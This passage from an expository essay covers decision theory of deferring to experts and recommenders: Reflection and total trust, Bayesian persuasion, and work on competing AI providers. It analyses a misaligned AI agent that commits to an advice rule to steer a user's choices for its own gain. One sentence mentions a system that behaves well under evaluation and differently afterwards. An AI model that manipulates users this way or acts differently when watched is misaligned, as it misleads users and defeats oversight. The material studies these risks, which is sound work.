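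Let D be the largest advantage over following him that he expects any fixed action to have in any state, and let c be an action that he expects to have this advantage. In a state where he expects this of c, he must choose c, because any action he liked better would have an expected advantage larger than D. Following him then gives the same utility as c, so c's actual advantage is zero. When the principal learns that he expects c to have an advantage of at least D, she therefore knows that the actual advantage is zero, which contradicts total trust. The full proof by Dorst and colleagues also deals with ties between actions, which takes several pages.

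### Experts who doubt themselves

An older principle, *Reflection*, requires the principal to adopt exactly the expert's probabilities once she learns them. Some statisticians build Reflection into the definition of an expert. *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* defines an expert as someone who shares your view of the world but knows more, so you would adopt his opinion if he revealed it. Skyrms's condition for trusting a consultation in advance is also a form of Reflection. If Reflection holds and both parties have the same utilities, they agree on the best action once the principal knows the expert's probabilities. His recommendations are therefore obedient, and the guarantee applies.

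Reflection fails when an expert is *modest*, which means unsure what the expert's probabilities are. This can happen because "the expert" may mean whoever in the room is best informed, rather than a particular person, and whoever that is may doubt that it is him. In the example of Herrmann and colleagues, the expert in state a gives probability 0.8 to being in state a, and so only 0.8 to the top row being the expert's probabilities. If the principal learns that the top row is the expert's, she can be certain that the state is a, but Reflection requires her to give it probability 0.8. No coherent principal can satisfy Reflection while leaving open that the expert is modest, yet a principal who follows this expert wins the even bet every time.

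Several philosophers therefore weakened the principle. Under *New Reflection*, the principal adopts the probabilities that the expert would have if he learned that his own probabilities were the expert's. In the example, learning this would make the expert certain of state a too, so he and the principal would agree. But New Reflection constrains only these hypothetical probabilities, and the expert makes decisions with his actual ones.

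Dorst and colleagues show the consequence with an anti-expert, who gives the true state probability 0.2 and the false one 0.8, whichever state is true. The principal again starts at 0.5. If he learned which probabilities were his own, he would become certain of the truth, as would she, so she satisfies New Reflection. But he takes the wrong side of every even bet, so she loses 1 for certain by following him, when she could have expected 0 by deciding alone. Requiring her probability to match her average estimate of his wouldn't exclude him, because both are 0.5. Total trust does exclude him, because if she learns that he gives state a at least 0.8, she knows that state a is false.

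Dorst earlier proposed a principle like total trust that applied only to probabilities, including conditional ones. For example, if the expert is at least 70% confident of something, the principal should be at least 70% confident of it too. Dorst conjectured that following this principle was enough for valuing an expert. *Deference Done Better* refutes the conjecture with an example of a principal who trusts an expert in this sense but shouldn't let him decide about one particular bet.

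| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Principal | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert in state 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Expert in state 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expert in state 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The expert accepts the bet in every state. The principal already knows he will, so she learns nothing from his acceptance and still expects to lose 0.26 on the bet. She trusts him on every yes-or-no question, but not on the bet's payoff, which is the quantity that matters here.

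### Which experts qualify

Total trust is hard to check directly, because it covers every quantity and every threshold. Dorst and colleagues give an equivalent test with two parts. First, the principal's probabilities must be a weighted average of the probabilities she thinks the expert might have. The principal who assigned 0.9 to state a fails this part, because the expert's probability for a is always 0.1 or 0.8, and no weighted average of those reaches 0.9. Second, each possible expert's probabilities must be a weighted average of the other possible experts' probabilities and those he would have if he learned that he was the expert.

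A small change in an expert's errors can make him fail the second part. Suppose the principal considers three states equally likely. In states 1 and 3, the expert gives the true state a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. In state 2, he gives states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16. She values this expert. If he instead gives them 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16 in state 2, nobody who thinks all three states possible can value him, although he still considers the true state the most likely. With these new probabilities, he refuses a bet that pays 5 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and −10 in state 3 when the true state is 1 or 3. In state 2, he expects to gain 1/8, so he accepts the bet and loses 1. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that total trust is rarely satisfied in practice, even when the expert shares the principal's goals.

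The principal also can't always choose between modest experts by asking who knows more. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026) gives an example with three equally likely states, in which a bet pays 3, 9 and −6 respectively. Two experts each update on what they have learned.

| Actual state | First expert has narrowed it down to | He | Second expert has narrowed it down to | He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
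| 1 | 1 or 3 | refuses | 1, 2 or 3 | accepts |
| 2 | 2 | accepts | 2 or 3 | accepts |
| 3 | 3 | refuses | 3 | refuses |

The first expert has ruled out at least as much as the second in every state. Yet following the first earns 9/3 = 3 on average, while following the second earns 12/3 = 4. Accepting the bet without advice earns 2. Blackwell's ranking of information sources doesn't apply, because these experts fail to draw conclusions from what they haven't learned. In state 1, for example, the first expert could reason that he would know if the state were 3, and so conclude that the state is 1.

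### Expected accuracy

A principal might let an expert decide because she thinks his estimates are more accurate than hers. Whether that is a good reason depends on how she measures accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty for inaccuracy that people minimise, in expectation, by reporting their honest estimates. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given to a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if she expects his estimate to be at least as accurate as hers under every proper scoring rule for that quantity.

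A principal who values an expert expects him to be more accurate than she is, because choosing an estimate and being penalised for its inaccuracy is itself a decision problem. The expert would choose his own estimate, so she prefers it to hers. The converse holds only if she expects him to be more accurate under all the scoring rules. Suppose the principal assigns three states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The expert recognises states 2 and 3 with certainty, but in state 1 he assigns the states probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. By squared error, she expects him to be more accurate than she is about every quantity. On the question of whether the state is 1, for instance, his expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128, while hers is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

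A bet that wins 1 in state 1 and loses 2 otherwise is worth taking for anyone whose probability for state 1 exceeds 2/3. She would take it and expects to gain 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The expert never gives state 1 more than 0.6, so he always refuses, and following him earns nothing. A scoring rule that put most of its weight on which side of 2/3 an estimate falls would have ranked her above him. Squared error spreads its weight over all odds, so his better performance at other odds hides the problem. A good Brier score therefore doesn't show that an expert is safe to follow in a particular decision.

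The rules must score estimates of quantities as well as probabilities. Levinstein showed in 2019 that the standard rules, which score only probabilities, correspond to trust on yes-or-no questions. The principal who is offered the bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 has that kind of trust. She expects the expert's probabilities to be more accurate than hers under all the standard rules, but she still expects to lose by following him.

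### Trust on a single question

People usually trust an expert only about some things. They may rely on a forecaster for the weather but not for share prices. The definitions can easily be limited to a particular question. A principal totally trusts an expert on a question if the condition holds, in both its "at least" and "at most" forms, for every quantity that the answer determines. She values him on the question if she would let him make any decision whose payoffs depend only on the answer.

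Trust restricted in this way differs from Reflection even when the expert has no doubts about himself. Levinstein's post *Local Trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who gives one of four probabilities for rain.

| Alice's probability for rain | How often she gives it | Principal's probability on hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

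Before hearing from Alice, the principal thinks rain is 40% likely. When Alice says 75%, the principal raises her own probability only to 70%, which violates Reflection. But if the principal learns only that Alice's probability is at least 75%, her own becomes exactly 75%, because the cases where Alice is certain of rain offset Alice's overconfidence when she says 75%. For every other threshold too, learning that Alice's probability is at least that high makes the principal's at least that high, so the principal totally trusts Alice about rain.

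Suppose a bet wins 28 cents if it rains and loses 72 cents if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the probability of rain is above 72%. The principal refuses if she decides alone. Alice accepts whenever she says 75% or 100%, and following her gains the principal 1.2 cents on average. If the principal hears Alice's exact probability and reconsiders, she accepts only when Alice says 100%, and gains about 1.9 cents on average. If she hears only "accept" or "refuse", she has no reason to overrule Alice, because the probability of rain given "accept" is 75%. So whether a recommendation is obedient can depend on how much else the expert says.

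An expert can also be too cautious. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal gives rain a probability of 0.5, and the expert will give it either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks he is so underconfident that she would take 0.6 as proof of rain and 0.4 as proof of no rain. She can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.5, he recommends buying only if his probability is 0.6, so she expects to gain 0.25 on average by following him, compared with 0 by deciding alone. At a price of 0.9, he never recommends buying, even if his probability is 0.6 and learning it would make her certain of rain. She wouldn't have bought at that price without advice either, so following him leaves her no worse off.

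This kind of trust covers only payoffs that depend on the weather. Suppose the bet at 28 to 72 cents is called off unless Alice says exactly 75%. She accepts it, but the principal expects to lose 2 cents when it goes ahead. The payoff now depends on Alice's forecast as well as on rain, so trust about rain doesn't cover it. A bookmaker who saw the forecast before deciding which bets to offer could exploit Alice in the same way. If the principal trusted Alice about every quantity, including those that depend on Alice's forecasts, and Alice had no doubts about herself, Reflection would have to hold.

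The theory of trust on one question is less complete than the general theory. Dorst and colleagues proved that valuing an expert on a question implies totally trusting him on it, but only conjectured the converse. For a single optional bet, the converse follows immediately, because the expert accepts the bet exactly when he assigns it an expected value of at least zero.

### Infinitely many states

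The theorem that total trust and valuing are equivalent assumes a finite number of states. Weatherson shows that with infinitely many states, each can hold without the other.

In his first example, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. For each whole number n, there is a bet that pays 2ⁿ if the coin is flipped more than n times and nothing otherwise. An expert learns only a lower bound on the number of flips, which always equals the actual number. If there were five flips, he learns that there were at least five. Bet five is then among the best available to him, but it pays only if there were more than five flips. The same happens for any number of flips, so following him always earns nothing, while every fixed bet has a positive expected value. The principal therefore doesn't value this expert, even though she totally trusts him.

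Weatherson grants that payoffs without an upper limit are a known source of paradox. His second example has bounded payoffs and finitely many options. The principal in it values an expert without totally trusting him, but trust fails only if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Neither example gives much reason to doubt the theorem for ordinary decisions with limited stakes. Still, Weatherson argues that infinite models can't be dismissed just because people are finite, since a scientist who treats a measurement as normally distributed is using one.

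### Two experts who may disagree

Suppose a principal would adopt either of two forecasters' probability of rain if she heard it alone. Dmitri Gallow proved in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (2018) that she can't consistently plan to split the difference when they disagree. If she satisfies Reflection for each forecaster and always plans to take the same weighted average of their probabilities, she must be certain that they will agree. Schwarz uses the natural idea of splitting the difference to introduce the problem in *How to serve two epistemic masters*.

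When there are finitely many possible forecasts, a short argument shows why. Suppose the highest probability that either forecaster ever gives is 0.9, and the first forecaster gives it. By Reflection, the principal's probability should be 0.9 before she hears the second forecaster. This probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might have after hearing him. He never goes above 0.9, so any chance of a lower forecast from him would pull the average below 0.9. He must therefore say 0.9 whenever the first does, and by the same reasoning the first must say 0.9 whenever he does. The argument then applies to the next highest forecast, and so on.

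The argument doesn't need fixed weights. According to Weatherson, Snow Zhang has proved that any rule that puts the principal's opinion strictly between two differing forecasts leads to the same result, if the forecasts can take only finitely many values. *Serving two epistemic masters* (2024) also extends Gallow's result to more methods of combining opinions, and considers imperfect trust in the experts as one way to avoid it.

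Weatherson shows that Zhang's restriction to finitely many values is essential. In his model, two experts give probabilities that the sum of three independent standard normal numbers is positive. One expert knows the first number and the other knows the sum of the first two, but a coin toss that the principal hasn't seen decided which expert is which. She would adopt either expert's probability if she heard it alone. When she hears two different probabilities, hers falls strictly between them, closer to the more extreme one, because an expert with more information tends to have more extreme opinions. Her weights therefore change with the forecasts. The argument from the highest forecast doesn't apply here, because the experts' probabilities can be arbitrarily close to 1 and so have no maximum.

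These results about Reflection still allow a principal to value each of two experts, since valuing compares each expert with deciding alone. They also allow her to satisfy Reflection for both, as long as she doesn't always set her probability to an average of theirs. Suppose rain has probability 0.5, and two forecasters make independent errors, each predicting correctly 70% of the time whether or not it rains. Each says 0.7 or 0.3, and she would adopt either forecast if she heard it alone. If they disagree, her probability is 0.5. If both say 0.7, her probability should rise to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84, which is higher than any average of their forecasts. She should then buy a ticket that costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, though either forecaster would turn it down.

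## Recommenders with other goals who commit to a rule

An expert who shares the principal's goals can still harm her if his probabilities are wrong, and a recommender with different goals may use perfect information against her. The standard model of the second problem assumes that both start with the same prior and that the recommender commits to a rule. Economists call it *Bayesian persuasion*, after Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 paper. Because the principal reconsiders after hearing him, he may as well choose among obedient rules, meaning those whose recommendations she would be willing to follow. Under these rules she earns at least her baseline. The remaining question is how much more she earns when he picks the rule that suits him best.

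### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge wants only a just verdict and thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, so she acquits if she learns nothing more. The recommender is a prosecutor whose utility is 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation in advance and must report its result honestly. A perfect investigation would get him a conviction in 30% of cases, but a less revealing one can get him convictions more often.

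Suppose the investigation leads him to recommend conviction for a share g of guilty defendants and a share h of innocent ones. The judge will follow a recommendation to convict only if 0.3g ≥ 0.7h. The conviction rate, 0.3g + 0.7h, then can't exceed 0.6g, which is at most 0.6. He reaches 0.6 by setting g = 1 and h = 3/7.

| He recommends | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
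| Acquit | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the judge hears "convict", the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so she is willing to convict. (If she broke ties the other way, he could still get her to convict by recommending it for slightly fewer innocent people.) When she hears "acquit", the defendant is certainly innocent. Following his recommendations makes her right with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the same as if she acquitted everyone. She knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, but no other response to his recommendations would make her right more often.

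The judge would have acquitted without a recommendation, and after "convict" she is indifferent between the two verdicts, so by the gain formula neither recommendation raises her expected utility above the baseline. Perfect information would raise it by 0.3. The prosecutor's payoff rises from 0 to 0.6 because he commits to a rule. If he could choose his recommendation after seeing the result, he would always say "convict", and she would ignore him.

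The same thing happens in any problem with two actions if the recommender always prefers the same one. If the principal would take that action anyway, he tells her nothing. Otherwise he recommends it as often as he can while she is still willing to follow the recommendation. If she strictly preferred the action whenever he recommended it, he could recommend it slightly more often, so he stops only where she is indifferent. In both cases her expected utility is the same as it would be without him, which is the minimum the guarantee allows.

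The decision maker's payoff can jump when the recommender's goals change only slightly. Suppose the prosecutor gets v for convicting an innocent person and still gets 1 for convicting a guilty one. For any positive v, he uses the same rule as before and her payoff stays at 0.7. If v is even slightly negative, he recommends conviction only for the guilty, and she is right every time.

The judge could also do better by committing to a rule, such as convicting only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor could then recommend conviction for only one in 21 innocent defendants, so the conviction rate would fall to 1/3 and the judge would be right in 29 of 30 cases. But she would have to follow the rule even when the evidence put the probability of guilt at 0.8 and convicting would more likely be just. The standard model rules out such a commitment by assuming that she reconsiders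 after every recommendation.

### How much of the surplus the principal can keep

When the principal has more than two actions, a self-interested recommender may have to leave her with some gain in expected utility. In Yachbes and Tardos's bit-guessing model, the user still earns a point for each correct guess, and the AI agent earns one for each of the n bits that she guesses to be 1, whatever the bit's true value. With a single bit, this is the prosecutor's problem. Yachbes and Tardos measure how much the user can earn if the agent commits to a rule that maximises its own expected score. If several rules do so, they take the one that is best for her.

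The argument starts from a trade-off. Take any bit and add the user's point to the agent's. If the bit is 1, the sum is at most 2. If the bit is 0, the sum is exactly 1, because either she guesses 0 and earns the point or she guesses 1 and the agent earns it. Let R be the user's expected score, S the agent's, and P the expected number of 1s in the string. Adding up over the bits gives

R + S ≤ n + P.

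In the judge's case, the two sides are equal, since 0.7 + 0.6 = 1 + 0.3. Because of the trade-off, any score the agent can be sure of reaching sets an upper limit on the user's score.

To find such a score, Yachbes and Tardos construct a simple rule. The agent draws a second string at random from the prior and sends the user both strings without saying which is real. She then thinks each is equally likely to be real. Where the strings have the same bit, she guesses that bit. Where they differ, she is indifferent and may as well guess 1. For example, on receiving 0110 and 0011, she guesses 0111. She guesses 0 only where both strings have a 0, so if a bit is 1 with probability p, she guesses 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². For the judge's p of 0.3, that is 0.51, less than the prosecutor's 0.6 but well above the 0.3 he would get from telling the truth.

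No obedient rule can make her guess 1 on that bit with a probability higher than 2p, or higher than 1 if p is above one half. The rule with two strings always gets the agent at least halfway from p to this cap. Substituting that into the trade-off gives

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2,

where R₀ is the user's baseline. Perfect information would raise her score from R₀ to n, so she keeps at most half of its value. Without advice, she can expect to get at least half the bits right, so R₀ is at least n/2 and R/R₀ is at most 3/2. This ratio limits how useful a misaligned agent can be to her. It doesn't promise her any gain, and her floor is still R₀.

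If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because each bit is in effect a separate trial and the recommendation leaves her expected score on each one unchanged. In the earlier example, the bits had probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, and her baseline was 1.3. The agent always recommends guessing 1 for the likelier bit and applies the prosecutor's rule to the other. It scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and she scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.

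The user gains little when the bits are nearly independent. Suppose every string has at least 1 − η times the probability it would have if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities of being 1. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the user then gains at most ηn. For example, let two bits each be 1 with probability 0.3, and let both be 1 with probability 0.10 instead of the 0.09 expected under independence. The strings 10 and 01 then have probability 0.20 each instead of 0.21, so η is 1/21. She can gain at most 2/21, or about 0.095, over a baseline of 1.4.

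Correlation can help the user because the agent sends one message about all the bits. This is mathematically equivalent to persuading n people who each guess one bit after hearing a public announcement. An announcement that leaves one listener barely willing to guess 1 may give another more information than the agent would like. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits, in which the third bit is 1 with probability 0.4 and each of the others is 1 with probability 0.5. The user's baseline is 3.1. One optimal rule for the agent uses four recommendations, each of which leaves the user with two equally likely candidates for the true string.

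| Recommended guess | Possible strings | Joint probability of each | Correct bits in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100111 | 100101, 100110 | 0.1 | 5, 5 |
| 011111 | 001000, 010111 | 0.2 | 2, 5 |
| 111011 | 100011, 111000 | 0.1 | 4, 4 |
| 111111 | 010111, 111000 | 0.1 | 4, 3 |

The agent scores 5 and the user scores 3.9, which is 39/31, or about 1.26, times her baseline. If the bits were independent but each kept its probability of being 1, the agent would score 5.8 and the user would stay at her baseline of 3.1. Yachbes and Tardos find a weighting of the obedience inequalities which implies that no obedient rule gives the agent more than 5. The trade-off then limits the user to 6 + 2.9 − 5 = 3.9. The highest possible ratio therefore lies between 1.26 and 1.5, and nobody has found its exact value.

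The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole string, that it always wants guesses of 1, and that every correct bit is worth the same to the user. The bound therefore doesn't cover a user who needs every bit right, as with a password. Yachbes and Tardos leave open what happens if the agent has only partial information, if each additional correct bit is worth less than the last, or if several agents compete.

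### A second recommender

A second opinion doesn't by itself help the judge. Suppose one prosecutor uses the rule above and a second reveals nothing. Both get the highest conviction rate she will accept, so neither has a reason to change his rule, and her expected utility stays at 0.7.

There is also an equilibrium in which both prosecutors reveal everything, because neither can then affect what she learns by changing only his own rule. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that such an equilibrium exists whenever the principal has a single best action in each state, even if each recommender can send only a few different messages. For example, four recommenders with ten possible messages each can identify any one of 1,000 actions in a way that no single one of them can spoil. But the recommenders may settle on a different equilibrium, so a guarantee has to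 cover every equilibrium.

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), as Yachbes and Tardos summarise it, Gentzkow and Kamenica identify conditions under which recommenders reveal at least as much information when they compete as when they collude. Their recommenders can correlate their signals freely, so each can add to what the others reveal. The result guarantees a judge who faces two prosecutors only 0.7, which is what she would get if they colluded.

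The judge's payoff rises from 0.7 to 1 when the prosecutor faces a defence attorney who gets 1 if she acquits. Either lawyer can reveal the truth on his own, so the prosecutor can guarantee a conviction rate of at least 0.3, and the defence attorney can keep it from going higher. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Ravindran and Cui prove that when recommenders' interests are exactly opposed in this way, a single principal with finitely many actions always learns enough to earn as much as she would with full information.

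### When the biases cancel out

Most competing recommenders are not exact opponents. Two drug companies both want patients to recover, but each also wants doctors to prescribe its own drug. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a condition that covers such cases. In their model, several AI providers each commit to a *conversation rule*, which specifies how the provider's system replies at every point in a conversation. They compare this to deploying a language model with fixed weights. The user knows the rules, talks to the systems and then takes an action that each provider cares about.

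Let u(a, ω) be her utility from action a in state ω, and Uᵢ(a, ω) provider i's, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. Some weighted average of the providers' utilities thus matches the user's to within ε, apart from a constant. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities. No single provider has to be close to her.

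Competition removes the biases on which recommenders disagree, but not those they share. Suppose each of two drug companies values the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. If the doctor has to prescribe one of the two drugs, the average of the companies' utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.15. The constant removes the 0.15, so ε is 0. If she could also prescribe nothing, averaging wouldn't cancel the companies' shared bias against that option. With equal weights, the best constant would then leave an ε of 0.075.

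Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim at the user's utility but miss it by random errors that average out to zero. With enough developers, a plain average satisfies the condition with high probability. For ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 independent systems to make ε at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Systems that share training data or methods probably share some errors, and adding more such systems would not remove the shared errors.

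Let V be the utility the user would get from a single recommender with exactly her goals. The three main results of Collina and colleagues differ in what the user does and in the other conditions they require.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Her utility in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to all the systems and makes the best use of what she learns | One aligned recommender could teach her the best action | At least V − 2ε |
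| Talks to all of them, reports her estimates honestly and chooses better actions more often, but not always | Her information and theirs overlap in a particular way | At least the full-information level minus 2ε and some error terms |
| Evaluates them all, then uses only the one that serves her best | None | At least V − 2ε |

To prove the result for a user who makes the best use of everything she learns, suppose she earns u* in some equilibrium. Any provider could switch to the rule that an aligned recommender would use, and she would then earn at least V. Because no provider gains by leaving an equilibrium, the weighted sum of the providers' utilities is no higher after the switch than before. Apart from the constant, that sum is within ε of the user's utility both before and after, so V − ε ≤ u* + ε, as required.

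Adding the inequalities works only if the user ends up taking the same actions in the same states whichever provider switches. Otherwise each inequality would be about a different outcome, and their weighted sum wouldn't match her utility in any of them. She therefore has to be able to learn her best action from one aligned recommender, because she will then take that action whichever recommender she learned it from.

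If she can learn only roughly what each action is worth, a small change in what she hears could make her switch to another action. Collina and colleagues avoid this by having her choice probabilities change gradually with her estimates. She chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to λ times its estimated utility, which economists call *quantal response*. A high λ means she nearly always takes the action that looks best. By not always taking it, she loses at most ln(m)/λ in expected utility, where m is the number of actions. She also has to report her current estimates honestly in each round, and her information and the providers' must be *substitutes*, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

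The bound for this case is very loose. With ten actions, a λ of 24 keeps the loss from imperfect choice below 0.1, but the formula then requires more than 10²⁷ rounds of conversation to keep the estimation error below 0.1 too. Real conversations may converge much faster than the worst case.

Evaluating all the systems and then using only one requires the fewest assumptions. If the decision maker earns less than V, she will choose any provider who switches to the ideal rule, and what happens next depends only on that rule. The outcome is therefore the same whichever provider switches, without any assumption about what she can learn. The providers in this model care only about her actions and gain nothing from being chosen. If they did gain from it, the argument would be stronger, because the providers she had passed over would have another reason to switch. However, she must be able to measure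 how well each system would serve her on the cases she will face. A system that behaved well under evaluation and differently afterwards would break the commitment the proof depends on.

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), by Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, found a similar effect for a principal who hears one message from a recommender of her choice. Competition among the recommenders gives her the value of the information unless their goals are perfectly aligned with one another. Collina and colleagues note that this result assumes that the recommenders are unsure of each other's goals and have some probability of fully sharing the principal's.

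In the model of Collina and colleagues, all the providers see the same evidence, but *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) lets each recommender see a different part of the truth, so none can reveal all of it alone. If the principal can commit to a randomised way of responding, she can make truthful reporting an equilibrium for any prior and get the highest payoff possible. She gains by giving up some freedom to reconsider, as does the judge who commits to a stricter standard.

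### Rivals who ignore each other

Several recommenders with offsetting biases do not help if each acts as though he were the only one. Collina and colleagues show this with another trial, in which the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a just verdict and 1 for an unjust one. When the judge convicts, the prosecutor gets the same payoff as she does and the defence attorney gets nothing. When she acquits, the lawyers' positions are reversed. The two lawyers' utilities therefore always add up to hers.

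A prosecutor who thinks he is the only recommender reveals nothing, because the decision maker convicts by default. A defence attorney who thinks he is the only recommender recommends acquittal for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones, the largest share for which she will still follow his recommendation. Combining what the two tell her gives her an expected utility of 5/3, the same as convicting everyone. Full information would give her 2.

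This is not an equilibrium. Half the guilty go free, so the prosecutor's expected utility is 2/3. If he notices what his rival is doing, he can raise it to 4/3 by revealing the truth, which also raises the judge's from 5/3 to 2. Her gain comes from the prosecutor's response, since both men were already advising her when hers was 5/3.

### Tests of the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect AI systems comes closer to a person's values than the best single system. They took 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral situations. A language model, gpt-4.1-mini, stood in for the person. It was prompted to judge as an everyday person with common sense, and it scored each action from 0 to 100. Another model rewrote this prompt in 100 ways, and each version produced a slightly different set of scores. The researchers fitted weights to part of the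 data and measured the errors on the rest. With all 100 versions, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version.

A test with real people used the average viewer ratings in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and 100 variations of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer. The best weighted average cut the error by about 71%, or about 75% without requiring the weights to add up to 1. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so a user can't get these gains just by averaging the systems' answers.

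Collina and colleagues' third test used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to Pew Research survey questions and the opinions that nine language models expressed on the same questions. For each of four groups of topics, they sampled 50 respondents and tried to match each one's answers with a mixture of the models. The best non-negative mixture consistently matched the answers more closely than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as they added models.

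These results make the condition more plausible, but they don't establish it. The theorems limit the largest error over all actions and states, whereas the tests measure an average of squared errors. A 52% cut in squared error corresponds to a cut of only about 31% in the typical size of an error. In the ETHICS test, the same model played both the human and the imperfect systems, with different prompts, which makes a match easier. Collina and colleagues repeated the ETHICS and MovieLens tests with more varied personas, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films, and found similar patterns.

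### Simulated competition

They also simulated the game in which the user picks one recommender. They used two invented tables of utilities, with three states and five recommenders each, and one table built from MovieLens, in which fans of six genres recommend films to an average viewer. The recommenders start with the rules they like best, then take turns offering a new rule whenever it would get them chosen and improve their own payoff.

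One of the invented tables shows how this can play out. In each of three states, one action gives the user 0.92, and a safe action gives her 0.78 in any state. Three of the recommenders each have a home state. A recommender gets 0.95 from the user's best action in its home state but only 0.10 from her best action in the other two. The safe action gives each of them 0.70 everywhere. If the states are equally likely, the competition can go through these steps:

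| Rule on offer | User | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Recommender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action in state 1, otherwise safe | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best action in states 1 and 2, otherwise safe | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Best action in every state | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Recommender 1 starts with its favourite rule. Recommender 2 raises its payoff from 0.50 to 0.58 by adding the best action for its home state, and the user prefers the new offer. Recommender 3 then does the same. The user ends up with the most she could get, and each recommender ends up with 0.38. Each would have had 0.70 if they had all kept to the safe action, so they would gain from agreeing not to compete. The equilibria that Collina and colleagues study allow only one recommender to change its rule at a time, so their theorems do not cover collusion.

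No weighted average of these three recommenders' utilities ranks the user's best action above the safe one in every state. The convex-hull condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a good outcome.

Even in the worst equilibrium found by exhaustive search, the user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound for any table or group of recommenders. It usually exceeded the bound and in a few cases equaled it. In most cases, adding a second recommender raised the user's utility significantly. For about a quarter of the groups in the MovieLens table, the simulated competition led to a better equilibrium than the worst one. The simulated recommenders named a single action in each state, so none could use a partly random rule like the prosecutor's.

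### Finding an equilibrium

All these guarantees apply to equilibria, which recommenders may be unable to find. A single recommender can compute his best rule efficiently by solving a linear program whose constraints are the obedience inequalities. Hossain and colleagues prove that with two recommenders, even finding one recommender's best response to the other's rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because each signal from the rival leaves the principal with a different belief, and the recommender has to choose one rule that works on all these beliefs at once, as if he were addressing a crowd of people with different priors.

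Finding an equilibrium is also hard when the principal is sometimes indifferent between actions. Hossain and colleagues show that the problem is then PPAD-hard (about as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game), even with two recommenders, two states and four actions, if the number of possible signals is large.

They therefore trained neural networks to search for *local* equilibria, in which no recommender can gain by slightly changing his rule. In tests on 1,250 randomly generated problems, the local equilibria they found typically gave the recommenders higher payoffs than full revelation would. Full revelation is the best outcome for the principal, so these equilibria can't leave her better off and may leave her worse off. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume equilibrium play in a highly complex game, and call for protocols that don't depend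 on that assumption.

### Advice designed to offset other advice

People who consult several sources often average what they hear instead of working out the rule behind each recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an advisor whose client does this. The client wants to estimate a number, may also ask a personal AI assistant, and treats every source as an honest but noisy measurement. The advisor can predict the assistant's answer, for instance by asking it himself, but he doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

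Suppose the right number is 100, her own guess is 80, and the assistant will say 120. Without the assistant, she gives equal weight to her guess and the advisor's number. With it, she gives the assistant half the weight and splits the rest between herself and the advisor. An advisor who wants her to reach 100 should then say the following:

| Chance that she asks the assistant | Advisor says | Her estimate without the assistant | Her estimate with it |
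|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | – |
| 1/2 | 112 | 96 | 108 |
| 1 | 80 | – | 100 |

The recommender overstates the number to offset the client's low guess, but lowers it the more likely she is to hear the assistant's high one. If he is certain whether she will hear it, he can bring her estimate to exactly 100. Otherwise, no single number is right for both cases, and Liu and Sinchaisri show that the remaining error grows with the client's trust in the assistant relative to her other sources.

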